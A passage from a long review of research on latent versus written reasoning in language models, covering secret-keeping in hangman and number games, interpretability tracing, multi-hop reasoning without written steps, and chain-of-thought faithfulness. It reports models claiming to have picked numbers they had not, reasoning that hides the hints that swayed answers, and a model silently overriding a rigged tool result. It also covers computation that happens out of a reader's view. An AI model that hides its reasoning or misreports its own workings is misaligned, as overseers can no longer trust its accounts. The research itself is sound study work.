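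Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compare these designs with written reasoning. They represent a problem as a diagram in which each calculation feeds into later ones. The diagram's size is the number of calculations, and its depth is the longest chain in which each calculation has to wait for the one before. For example, adding 64 numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes 63 additions but only six rounds. Written reasoning does one calculation at a time, so it needs a number of steps proportional to the size. Latent reasoning can do a whole round at once if the network is large enough, so it needs a number of steps proportional to the depth.

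Xu and Sato also prove a more general result for inputs of length n, where the number of steps grows like (log n)ᵏ. With that many steps, latent reasoning can solve exactly the problems in a class called TCᵏ, which circuits with about (log n)ᵏ layers of gates can solve. Written reasoning with the same number of steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹, whose circuits have fewer layers. If TCᵏ contains problems that TCᵏ⁻¹ does not, as Xu and Sato assume, latent reasoning is strictly more powerful for that number of steps.

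Their experiments with small models support the same conclusion. A looped model evaluated arithmetic expressions with 99.4% accuracy after four loops, while a model that wrote out its steps reached 82.5% after 64 steps. The results were closer when the models had to decide whether two points in a network were connected. The looped model reached 99% after eight loops, and the model that wrote out its steps reached 100% after 64.

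Written reasoning has its own advantage, because it can use chance. Suppose we want to estimate how many ways a large map can be coloured so that no neighbouring countries match. If there are plenty of colours, a good method is to start with one valid colouring and keep recolouring countries picked at random, rejecting any change that makes neighbours match. After enough changes, the result is close to a random choice from all the valid colourings, and many such results can be used to estimate the total. A model that writes its reasoning can do this because drawing tokens supplies the randomness. Latent reasoning of the kind Xu and Sato study makes no random draws until it produces an output token. They prove that written reasoning can approximate some counts that latent reasoning cannot, assuming that chance makes some of these counting problems easier.

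A model that reasons in hidden text can keep an arbitrary secret from the user, because that text contains random draws that the visible conversation does not determine. A latent reasoner, which reasons in numbers rather than words, cannot do this unless engineers add a source of randomness. It does far more computation where nobody can read it, but its text and weights still determine everything it does, so it has no more private information than an ordinary model.

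### The hangman theorem

In hangman, a host thinks of a word and shows a blank for each letter. The player guesses letters, and the host fills in those that occur in the word. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, argue that a model that sees only the public conversation cannot play the host properly. They define four terms:

- A public-only chat agent is one whose reply depends only on the conversation so far and the latest message, though it may choose at random among possible replies.
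- A private state interactive task is one in which the agent must privately choose a secret and then answer every message by a fixed rule that depends on the secret.
- Hidden-state consistency means that, for some fixed secret, all the agent's replies are the ones the rule gives for that secret.
- Public underdetermination means that, until the rules of the game settle the secret, the conversation fits at least one other secret as well.

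According to the theorem, no public-only agent can guarantee both consistency and underdetermination. The proof is easy to follow with an example:

1. The board shows _ A _ E, and the guesses so far fit both CAKE and LANE.
2. The player guesses K. If the secret is CAKE, the host must fill in the K. If it is LANE, he must say that there is no K.
3. The conversation is the same in both cases, so a public-only host gives each reply with the same probability in both.
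4. He cannot be certain to give the right reply in both cases.
5. Choosing at random does not help, because the two cases require different replies.

In this proof the secret varies while the conversation stays the same. That is reasonable for a person, who might have thought of either word after the same request. But a host could instead follow a fixed rule, counting the letters in the player's opening words and taking the word at that position in a long list. "Let's play hangman. You be the host" has 27 letters, so he takes the 27th word, CAKE. He writes nothing down. Whenever the player guesses, he repeats the count, finds CAKE again and answers correctly.

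His replies always fit one fixed secret, and until late in the game the conversation also fits other words. He therefore meets both conditions, although he relies only on the public conversation. The proof does not apply to him because he could not have had LANE in mind after that request, so the theorem is too strong. Baldelli and colleagues come close to noticing this in an appendix, where they say a model that always took the most probable token would settle on a single secret for a given prompt.

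The argument does show that a public-only host must always have the same secret after the same words. This often matters little, because a player who did not know the host's rule could not work out the word. But if she began two games in the same way, she would get the same word twice, and anyone with the host's word list and rule could find it immediately. A language model could in principle keep this kind of secret by private computation alone.

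### Testing hosts for a secret word

To find out whether models do this, Baldelli and colleagues tested four open models. After four turns of hangman, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one they asked the model to reveal its word, and in the others they asked about five words that fitted the board, including the revealed one. A host with a secret word should say yes to that word and no to the other four. Nobody can run this test on a person, because it requires asking different questions at the same point in the same conversation.

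Each figure below is the percentage of 50 games in which the host passed.

| What the host could read | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Also all its own earlier reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Also a short private note, updated each turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

Four existing memory systems for chatbots did no better than the public conversation alone, scoring at most 14%. They saved what the player said, such as that she wanted to guess the letter "h", but not the host's word. The private note contained the word, in a form like "secret: puzzle".

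In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness so that a medical student could practise diagnosis. Notes helped the other three models considerably, but Qwen3 32B passed at most 20% of the time, whatever kind of memory it had. Baldelli and colleagues found that it tended to reveal the illness, so having a private place to store it helped little.

The models also strongly favoured certain words. GPT-OSS 120B named "planet" more often than any other word, and GPT-OSS 20B most often named "python". A host that always used "planet" as its secret word would have passed the test without any private memory. GPT-OSS 120B could have done this, but when it had only the public conversation to go on, it often said yes to several different words. The theorem alone therefore does not explain its failure.

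The problem became visible in a commercial system in November 2025, when Baldelli and colleagues played hangman with Gemini 3, which showed a summary of its reasoning. On the first turn, the summary gave the word as GALAXY. They then asked whether the word contained an A. The summary for the second turn gave the word as JUNGLE, and Gemini answered no.

### Testing models for a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used a simpler test. They told a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, inserted a scripted reply in which the model confirmed that it had, and asked "Is the number you're thinking of 1?" They repeated this in 200 separate conversations for each of the ten numbers, and tested 17 models.

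If a model really picks a number and answers honestly, it says yes to 7 exactly as often as it has picked 7, and likewise for the rest. It always picks one number from the ten, so the rates must add up to 1:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

Seven of the 17 models had a sum of 0 because they answered "no" every time, whatever the number. This may be because "no" is usually the right answer when someone guesses which of ten numbers was picked. Three other models had sums within 0.2 of 1, including an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with 1.085. The reported sum for o1-mini is −0.005, which must be a mistake, since rates cannot add up to less than 0.

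A model that picked a number and answered honestly about it would have a sum of 1, so a sum of 0 shows that a model did not do this. But a model that ignored the request and said yes to a random tenth of all questions would also score 10 × 0.1 = 1. GPT-4o said yes in 60.5% of conversations when asked about 7, 20% when asked about 6 and 12.5% when asked about 8. It might have picked different numbers in different conversations, or it might have picked none and been more likely to say yes to numbers that people often choose. Because each conversation contained only one question, the test cannot distinguish between these explanations. When Huang and colleagues changed the range, the sum was 2.18 for the numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for those from 1 to 20, so the result near 1 was probably a coincidence.

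They ran two further experiments, which are also hard to interpret. In one, a model had to think of an object and answer questions such as whether the object was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, and answered 250 questions without a contradiction in 13.5% of games. Even when the researchers told it at every step which object to think of, it avoided contradictions in only 21% of games, and in 27.5% when they also gave it the correct rankings. Many of its contradictions must therefore have come from bad comparisons rather than from lacking an object.

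The other experiment was like a card trick. The model had to think of four numbers, repeat them, move some, set one aside and discard most of the rest. If it follows the instructions, the last number left always matches the one it set aside. Most of the models that answered immediately succeeded less than 6% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, succeeded in all 150 trials. But R1 may not have been thinking of four numbers all along, since it could have made them up when the final question came and worked through the whole trick in its reasoning before answering. A model could also succeed by giving the same number, such as seven, for both the last number left and the one set aside.

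### A host that never slips

Kocakir and Ugurdag tested a current system in November 2026 with the game Bulls and Cows. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are correct and in the right place, and how many occur elsewhere in the number. The first digit can't be zero, so there are 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possible numbers. That is few enough for a computer to check which ones remain after every answer.

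ChatGPT Voice played five number-guessing games. It said each time that it had picked a number, and in every game it contradicted itself by the seventh turn. In the fourth game, its first six answers ruled out every number except 73685, but when the players guessed 73685, it said that only two digits were correct. In four of the games, it named a number when the players gave up and asked for it, but that number contradicted most of its earlier answers. In the other game, it said that it had forgotten the number.

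Five games in one language on one account is a small sample, but the transcripts are public, so anyone can check the contradictions. Kocakir and Ugurdag also simulated a host that ignores its earlier answers and gives each reply with the probability that it would be correct for a random number. This host had contradicted itself by the fifth turn in 79% of games.

But a host without a number does not have to contradict himself. After every guess, he can list the numbers that fit all his earlier answers, pick one at random and answer as if it were the secret. Kocakir and Ugurdag call him the superposition host. No single game could reveal that he had no number, because his answers have the same probabilities as those of a host who picked a number at random and kept it. In their simulations, players needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host. A dishonest host who always chose the answer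 that left the most possible numbers raised the average to 8.37, also without contradicting himself.

Wittgenstein suggested that we judge "Now I can go on!" by what the speaker does next. This would not work for the superposition host's "I have picked a number", because picking a number is an event that either has or hasn't happened. He could play perfectly for years and the claim would be false every time. The two hosts would still behave differently if we could stop a game halfway and replay the rest of it many times. The honest host would reveal the same number each time, and the other would reveal different ones. Ryle could accept this difference, since dispositions include what people would do on occasions that never arise.

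Players can protect themselves if a program outside the model picks the number and publishes a code made from it that nobody can turn back into the number but anyone can check at the end. Kocakir and Ugurdag recommend this, along with letting the program work out the score.

### What current systems keep between turns

These failures depend partly on what companies do with a model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI describes a conversation in which the model's answers carry over to the next step but its reasoning does not. In such a system, a model hosting a game of hangman can write "the word is PLANET" in its hidden reasoning and reply with six blanks, but the word will be missing from its input on later turns.

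Many newer systems can keep the reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI now has a setting that adds the available earlier reasoning to what the model reads. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, lists the setting for GPT-5.6 and later. Anthropic's *Context windows* says that recent Opus and Sonnet models, as well as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, keep earlier reasoning by default, while older ones drop it. Anthropic returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the developer's program sends back with each new message.

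This arrangement can fail in a way that human memory does not. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read the reasoning blocks of Claude Fable 5.1. If a developer switched from Fable to Opus in the middle of a game, Opus would see the blanks but not the word. If the developer switched back, Fable would be able to read the word again.

So some chatbots now have somewhere to keep a secret, but the model has to write it down first. These documents are for developers who build their own products, and Kocakir and Ugurdag note that nobody outside the companies knows whether consumer voice products keep reasoning between turns.

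### An early test for inner speech

Before models wrote hidden reasoning, the philosophers Mann and Gregory looked for signs that a language model was talking to itself. In *Might text-davinci-003 have inner speech?*, they questioned a model closely related to the one behind the original ChatGPT. They defined inner speech as internal representations that have the structure of language and that the agent both produces and has access to.

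They began by asking the model whether it had inner speech. It said that it did and quoted the last thing it had said to itself. They then asked for only the last word of an answer, which people would usually find by running through the rest silently. The model said "Armstrong" when asked for the first man on the moon. But when asked for the last word of the second line of "Jingle Bells", it said "bells". A person would sing the line silently and say "sleigh". When they asked about rhymes, the model was right about "dog" and "log" but denied that "shorten" rhymes with the made-up word "lorten", explaining that one had the vowel "o" while the other had the vowel "o".

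Mann and Gregory concluded that it would take a very generous reading of these answers to find inner speech in them. That seems right, but even good answers would not have proved much, because a model can learn that "dog" rhymes with "log" from the many poems and lists that pair them. The model's own statement that it had inner speech is no better evidence than ChatGPT's claim to have picked a number.

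Hidden written reasoning fits their definition much better, because the model produces it in words and reads it as it continues. A newer model could write out the second line of "Jingle Bells" where the user cannot see it and then reply "sleigh". If we call that inner speech, some models have it, but only because the company hides text it could just as well show.

### Saying "I've picked a number"

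A model that says it has picked a number when it has not may seem not to have understood the request, because it has neither picked one nor knowingly refused to. Kocakir and Ugurdag regard such a claim as a false statement by the model about its own state, even if unintentional.

But people can understand an instruction and fail to follow it. A tired father whose daughter tells him to think of a number may say "Got one" without thinking of any, and then make up his answers, even though he understood her. Turing's clerk would have a better excuse, because if he picked a number and left the room without writing it down, he wouldn't know what it was when he came back. He too would have understood the request, and his only mistake would be to keep playing instead of admitting that he had lost the number.

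The model may likewise understand what it means to pick a number but be wrong about whether it has done so. In the middle of a game of hangman, Baldelli and colleagues asked three chatbots whether the secret word was written anywhere they could see. All three admitted that it was not, and GPT-5.1 explained that it had no hidden place to store a word. However, the researchers had asked them to be completely honest and had almost told them what to say. Gemini's reply is more interesting because Gemini suggested publishing a fingerprint of the word before starting again, which nobody had mentioned. It evidently grasped that a fair host must not change the word. But a fingerprint would only let the player check the word at the end, not help the host remember it, so Gemini had understood only part of the problem.

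A more revealing test would be to ask a model before the game whether it could keep a number in mind, and what it would need for that. A model that understood both the request and its own workings would ask for somewhere to write the number, or offer to be the guesser.

The contradictions in Bulls and Cows are weaker evidence of misunderstanding than they seem. An honest host only has to compare two numbers, but a host without a number has to work out which answers still fit everything he has said. Most people would soon make mistakes doing this in their heads. The superposition host, who never picks a number, does it perfectly, so he must know the rules at least as well as the honest host.

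## Whether a model's written reasoning is what produces its answers

A model that writes out its reasoning resembles Turing's clerk, who leaves the whole state of his work on paper. But the clerk writes after each small step, whereas a model passes every token through many layers and might take several steps there before writing anything. Whether any language model does all its reasoning in its output is therefore a factual question. Researchers have looked for unwritten steps inside models and have also given models multi-step problems to answer without writing out any reasoning.

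### Dallas, Texas, Austin

To complete the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person has to know that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes it with "Austin" without mentioning Texas. It may have first identified the state as Texas, or it may only have learned in training that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

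Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated this in four steps:

1. They built a replacement model, which imitates the original's activations using 30 million features. A feature is a component that becomes active for a limited range of texts, such as those about Texas, so researchers can often give it a label.
2. They traced how the features affected one another as the replacement model read the sentence. The features for "Dallas" activated those for "Texas", which combined with those for "capital" to make "Austin" more probable. A shortcut also led more directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".
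3. They suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model. The "Texas" features weakened, and the model named the capitals of other states.
4. They suppressed the "Texas" features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

The last step is much better evidence than finding the "Texas" features alone would have been. A model might represent Texas whenever it reads about Dallas and still get its answer some other way. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies in which networks found the fact they needed for the second step, but their later layers often didn't use it. If the "Texas" features had made no difference, the model would still have answered "Austin" after the swap. It answered "Sacramento" rather than some random word, so its later layers must have been finding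 the capital of whichever state the earlier layers supplied.

The features belong to the replacement model, which only approximates the original. But the original model answered "Sacramento", as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, so the test does not depend entirely on the replacement. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is a more serious limit. They showed that a model can take two steps without writing down the first, but not how often models do so.

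### Planning a rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku also prepared for words it had not yet reached. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the first line of a couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it began the second line, so it did not wait until the end of that line to look for a rhyme.

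When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also planted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the planted word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In the carrot couplet, making the same change anywhere else in the text had no effect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar plan in Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model.

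The words "His hunger was like a" depended partly on a word the model had not written. The model did this computation privately but used no private information, because the text up to the line break determined the plan. The model does not appear to plan this way every time, since Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Planning one line is also much easier than planning a long argument. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether the activations at the start of a model's written reasoning could predict how long the reasoning would be. For most tasks they predicted it badly. They did well on two tasks, but in those the length of the reasoning followed the length of the question. When the model had to trace a path through a network of points, the length depended on the path, and the early activations predicted it poorly. If models worked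 out the whole argument silently and then copied it down, we would expect these activations to predict its length better.

### How many steps a model can take without writing

Researchers call each fact that a model has to combine to solve such problems a hop. "What element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" takes two hops, since Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon. "What is the state flower of the 34th state to join the US?" also takes two.

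Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, had models answer multi-step questions immediately, without writing out any reasoning. He chose the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score less than 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

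No model did much better than chance with four hops. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are slightly less certain because users cannot switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt tried to prevent it from reasoning by writing the start of its reply, and he marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back. He admits a small chance that it sometimes reasoned in text he never received.

He got the scores for Opus and Gemini by putting the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. Without the numbers, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%. The numbers contain no information about Tesla or radon, but the network computes activations for each one, which it can use to work on the question before it answers. Repeating the question several times helped about as much.

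Without written reasoning, current models answer multi-step questions much better when the facts are in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models with written reasoning switched off, on questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", which requires two steps, or hops. The researchers first checked that each model knew every separate fact. Models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered only 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions from memory, and at most 12% of those with four hops or more. When the researchers put the facts in the prompt under invented names, mixed with 16 misleading chains of similar facts, all three models scored at least 94% on questions of up to three hops, although Kimi, the best of them, fell to 29% at six.

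A likely reason for the difference is that the layers run in a fixed order. Suppose a network stores Spielberg's year of birth in an early layer but doesn't identify him as the director of *Jaws* until a later one. By then it is too late to use the early layer in that pass. If the network writes "Steven Spielberg", the name goes through all the layers again, and the early layer can supply the year.

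Other things besides the number of hops can make a problem hard. Detkov and colleagues also gave the same three models a list of the links in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The models could almost always name a neighbour of a given point, but they named a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. Finding such a point meant following many paths instead of one and checking that no direct link existed.

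Smaller models can fail at much simpler problems. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with eight billion weights trained on a trillion tokens. Researchers told them when three people were born and that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three, then asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. The models did hardly better than guessing among the three years. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models that had learned invented facts in extra training could not combine two of them, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with an ordinary one. How far a model can reason without writing therefore depends a good deal on its size and on how it learned the facts.

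Written steps still make a large difference to new models on some tasks. *AbductionBench* (2026) tests whether models can find the best explanation for a set of facts. On inputs of more than 2,000 tokens, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 27.5% when it answered immediately and 85.8% when it wrote three or four steps. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the first score covers all the long inputs, while the second covers only those on which the model wrote three or four steps, which may have been easier. The model scored only 33.3% when it wrote eight steps, but this does not show that the extra steps did harm, since harder problems tend to need longer reasoning.

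Written and unwritten reasoning also work together. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that can take two hops per written step could in principle reason twice as far as one that can take only one hop, in the same number of written steps.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Even when a model writes its reasoning down, it may leave out something that influenced its answer. Researchers usually test this with hints:

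1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers, say, B.
2. They ask it the same question again with a hint that the answer is C, such as a remark that an expert favours C.
3. If the model changes its answer to C, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such hints could change models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Those models had no special training in written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test two newer models that had such training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

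Young asked 12 open-weight models 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rate also varies with the kind of hint. In a different study that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

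Results also depend on whether researchers read a model's reasoning or its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both for words referring to the hint in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced a model. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint and the final answer did not. Only 11.8% had no mention in either. But a model can mention a hint without admitting its influence. It might write that the user prefers C and then give an unrelated reason for choosing C, and the search would still count that as a mention.

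Models also leave things out of their written reasoning when no hints have been planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model might say yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. The reasoning for each answer could look sensible on its own. Both answers cannot be right, so something other than the comparison was probably pushing the model towards yes.

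These tests show that written reasoning is often an incomplete explanation of a model's answer, but they don't show that the reasoning has no effect on it. A juror who dislikes the defendant's face may examine the evidence more suspiciously and find a real hole in his alibi. The juror's explanation of the guilty verdict will leave out the dislike, but he might not have voted to convict without the hole in the alibi.

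### Whether models can describe their own workings

A model can also misdescribe its workings when nobody has tried to influence it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated that the sum was near 92, and at the same time another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ended in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

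Schoolbooks explain addition that way, and the model had presumably learned the explanation from similar text. It had learned to add differently, as training adjusted its weights until its predictions improved, and nothing in that process required the explanation to match the method the model used.

People make similar mistakes. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers then secretly swapped the pictures and asked participants to explain their choice. Many did not notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

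A true description would not be enough either, because a model might have learned it from human writing. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, therefore propose that a model's report about itself is introspective only if it is accurate and the state it describes helped to cause it. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it had written it. Its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. Other parts of the description might loosely fit what happened in the network, but Comșa and Shanahan think Gemini was most probably imitating what human writers say.

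Their successful example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words and that the model cannot read directly. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the probabilities are 60% for "blue", 30% for "red" and 10% for "green", a temperature of 0.5 lowers the chance of "green" to about 2%, and a temperature of 1.5 raises it to about 16%.

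Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its own sampling temperature was high or low. At 0.5 it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and judged the temperature low. At 1.5 it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains and judged the temperature high. Gemini was not always right, but when it was, the temperature had affected the sentence, which had then affected the report.

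A stranger who read the same sentence could have made the same judgement, so Gemini had no special access to its temperature. Comșa and Shanahan accept this, because they do not think introspection requires special access. But we can learn little about unspoken processing from the example, since Gemini judged its temperature by reading its own written output.

Some evidence suggests that models have more direct access to their own states. Comșa and Shanahan mention a study by Binder and colleagues in which models learned to predict their own behaviour slightly better than other models could predict it, though only on short tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention an experiment by Jack Lindsey, who planted states in models' activations and found that the models could sometimes report what he had planted. The models could not have learned this from the text. But a planted state might also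 make a model more likely to use certain words, so a correct report doesn't necessarily mean that the model detected the state.

In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) object that terms such as "introspection" have a narrow technical meaning for researchers but suggest much more to everyone else. In Lindsey's work, a model shows introspective awareness if it "can describe some aspect of its internal state". A model could meet that definition without experiencing anything.

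Models can also hold an internal state while they do something else. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, held "rabbit" while it wrote the words leading up to it, without being asked to. But the number games show that models are much worse at holding a state on request when the text does not determine what that state should be.

### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers can train another network to describe a model's activations instead of relying on what the model says about itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used two altered copies of the model under study. One turns a list of activations into a few sentences of English, and the other is trained to rebuild the activations from those sentences. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. Anthropic wrote in its announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), that activations "encode Claude's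 thoughts", and presented the method as a way of turning those thoughts into text.

In one test, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to calculate the answer with a program. The researchers had rigged the program to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and had relied on that number instead of the program's. The researchers then traced its features and found one for numbers ending in 91 that was active before the program ran and influenced the answer more than the 492 did. So the most important calculation took place in the activations, even though the text contained a different result from the program.

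But the descriptions often contain false details. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records included a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for recurring themes and checking them by other means.

Šekrst and Geld make the more basic criticism that the training rewards descriptions for identifying a state, not for explaining what it does. They imagine a description that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second network may need only the first part to rebuild the activations. If so, the description would be rewarded just as much if its second part said that the model was estimating the reader's social class.

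This is right about the training score, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not rely on it alone. They changed "rabbit" and related words to "mouse" and its counterparts in a description of the carrot poem, then used the second network to turn the edited description into a change in the activations. In about half of their attempts, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house" instead. This is the same kind of evidence as the swap from Texas to California, but less reliable. Šekrst and Geld accept such tests and want researchers to apply them more often to claims in the descriptions about what a state is for.

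### A working part of the reasoning or a report on it

A model might rely on its written reasoning to reach its answer, just as a pupil relies on the 270 and the 108 she has written down when she adds them. The reasoning might also be a report on how the model reached its answer. Researchers can test whether the model relies on the text by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes. To check whether the report is faithful, they have to know what led to the answer and compare that with the text.

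In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. Young reports that the effect on the answers varied a great deal from task to task, and according to Šekrst and Geld the answers often stayed the same. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors, and concludes that whether they affect what the model writes next depends on how difficult the task is. Consistent with this, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, but that their reasoning tends to be more faithful when they need it to get the answer right.

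Finding the same ideas in a model's written reasoning and its activations does not establish that the reasoning produces the answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for concepts that were active both when a model reasoned in writing and when it answered directly. They then removed these concepts from the activations and measured how much less probable the answer became. The overlap did not reliably show how much the answer depended on the shared concepts.

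Lindsey and colleagues found both faithful and unfaithful reasoning in the same model. When asked for a calculation involving the square root of 0.64, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and its activations confirmed this. The researchers then asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand as 4. The model cannot calculate that cosine itself, but it divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, it wrote a cosine that led to that answer.

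In the cosine case, the model had its conclusion before it began, so the written steps may have contributed little. But written steps can give a false account of what the model did even when the answer depends on them. Suppose a model has to double the sum of 36 and 59. It writes that 6 and 9 make 15, that it carries the 1, that the sum is therefore 95, and that twice 95 is 190. If someone changed the 95 to 96 before the model doubled it, and the model then wrote 192, that would show that the answer depends on the written number. But if the model had found 95 by combining a rough estimate with a last digit, it never carried the 1, and its account of the addition would be false.

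Conversely, written working can describe the reasoning faithfully without producing the answer. A pupil might multiply 27 by 14 in her head, say "378", and then write down exactly the steps she took. Rubbing out those steps would not change her answer.

Text can sometimes improve a model's answers regardless of its content. Greenblatt's models answered more questions correctly when he inserted the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no reasoning. If a model does worse without its written steps, the cause may be only the loss of the extra computation that came with them. A change such as 95 to 96 is a better test because it alters the content of the text but not its length.

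For long problems, the evidence favours the view that written reasoning helps produce the answer. Models rarely manage four hops from memory without writing, and their early activations are usually little help in predicting how long the reasoning will be. Written reasoning is less reliable as an account of how a model reached its answer, because models often leave out what influenced them and sometimes describe steps they did not take. If reasoning includes linking Dallas to Texas, no model in these studies did all its reasoning in its output. On a ten-step problem, a model that writes may still be quite like Turing's clerk, except that it can take two or three steps between notes, and the notes may misdescribe how it took them.

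## Arguments over whether language models understand, and what they ask of hidden processing

Researchers who agree about what happens inside a language model may still disagree about whether it understands, because they differ on what understanding requires. Some require only that the model use words well. Others require a particular inner organisation, or a mental state such as an intention behind the words. One way to find out what each view requires of hidden processing is to imagine hiding a model's written reasoning from the user, without changing a word of it, and see who would have to change their verdict.

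### Inference and reference

Understanding a word involves at least two things, which Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, keeps apart. Inferential understanding is a grasp of how words bear on one another, for example that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle. Referential understanding connects words with what they are about, such as "car" with cars. Søgaard sorts other researchers' views into five positions:

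| Position | Do models grasp inferences? | Do their words refer to things? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Inner map | Yes | Yes, because their representations have a structure like that of the world |
| Shared history | Yes | Yes, because they learned the words from people who used them to refer |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on people's feedback |

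Søgaard doubts that anyone holds the syntax-only position. A model can memorise only a small part of the text it learns from, so it has to guess most missing words. Guessing well in a physics textbook takes some grasp of how its statements connect.

Søgaard's evidence for an inner map comes partly from translation. An English model might place "dog" close to "cat" and far from "Tuesday", and a German model might arrange "Hund", "Katze" and "Dienstag" in much the same way. Researchers can use such similarities to build a bilingual dictionary without giving either model any translations. This only matches words with other words, but researchers have also matched words with representations of images, which is better evidence of a connection with something beyond text. He calls this weak reference because it links words to other representations of the world, not to the world itself.

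If a shared history were enough for reference, any model trained on human text would have it, however badly the training went. Søgaard imagines two models that both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on a link between "slams" and "door", the other on a link between "Benny" and "door". The model that relies on "slams" plainly understands better, but we couldn't tell that from their history, because both learned from the same text.

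He also objects to the chatbots-only position. Suppose engineers train a model on people's feedback, but it already answers so well that none of its weights change. On this position, its words would now refer to things, while those of an untouched copy would not. Søgaard finds this absurd, though it may be less absurd for reference than he thinks, since a perfect forgery of a banknote is still not money. But the two models would answer every question in the same way, and it is much harder to believe that only one understood the questions. Søgaard's own position, the sixth, is that inner maps and shared history both contribute. Maps may matter more for colour words, and history more for people's names.

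### When good use is enough

If understanding a sentence consists in knowing how to use it, the argument that language models understand is short:

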